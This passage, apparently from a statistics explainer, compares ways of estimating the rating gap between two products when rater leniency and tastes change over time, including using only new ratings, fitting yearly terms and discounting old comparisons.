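Using only new ratings gives the right answer in both columns because the company kept some users on A. If it had withdrawn A, there would be no new ratings of A to use. This method is also noisier than fitting a term for each year to all the data. If each rating has noise of one star, the typical error in the gap between A and B is 0.11 stars with only new ratings, compared with 0.07 with all the data.

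Discounting old comparisons, as Son's method does, gets the order right in both cases. Leniency cancels out within each comparison, so the discount only has to account for changes in taste. The rule for when to keep old ratings still applies, but D is now the change in taste alone. If tastes change more slowly than leniency, old comparisons can keep more weight than old star ratings.
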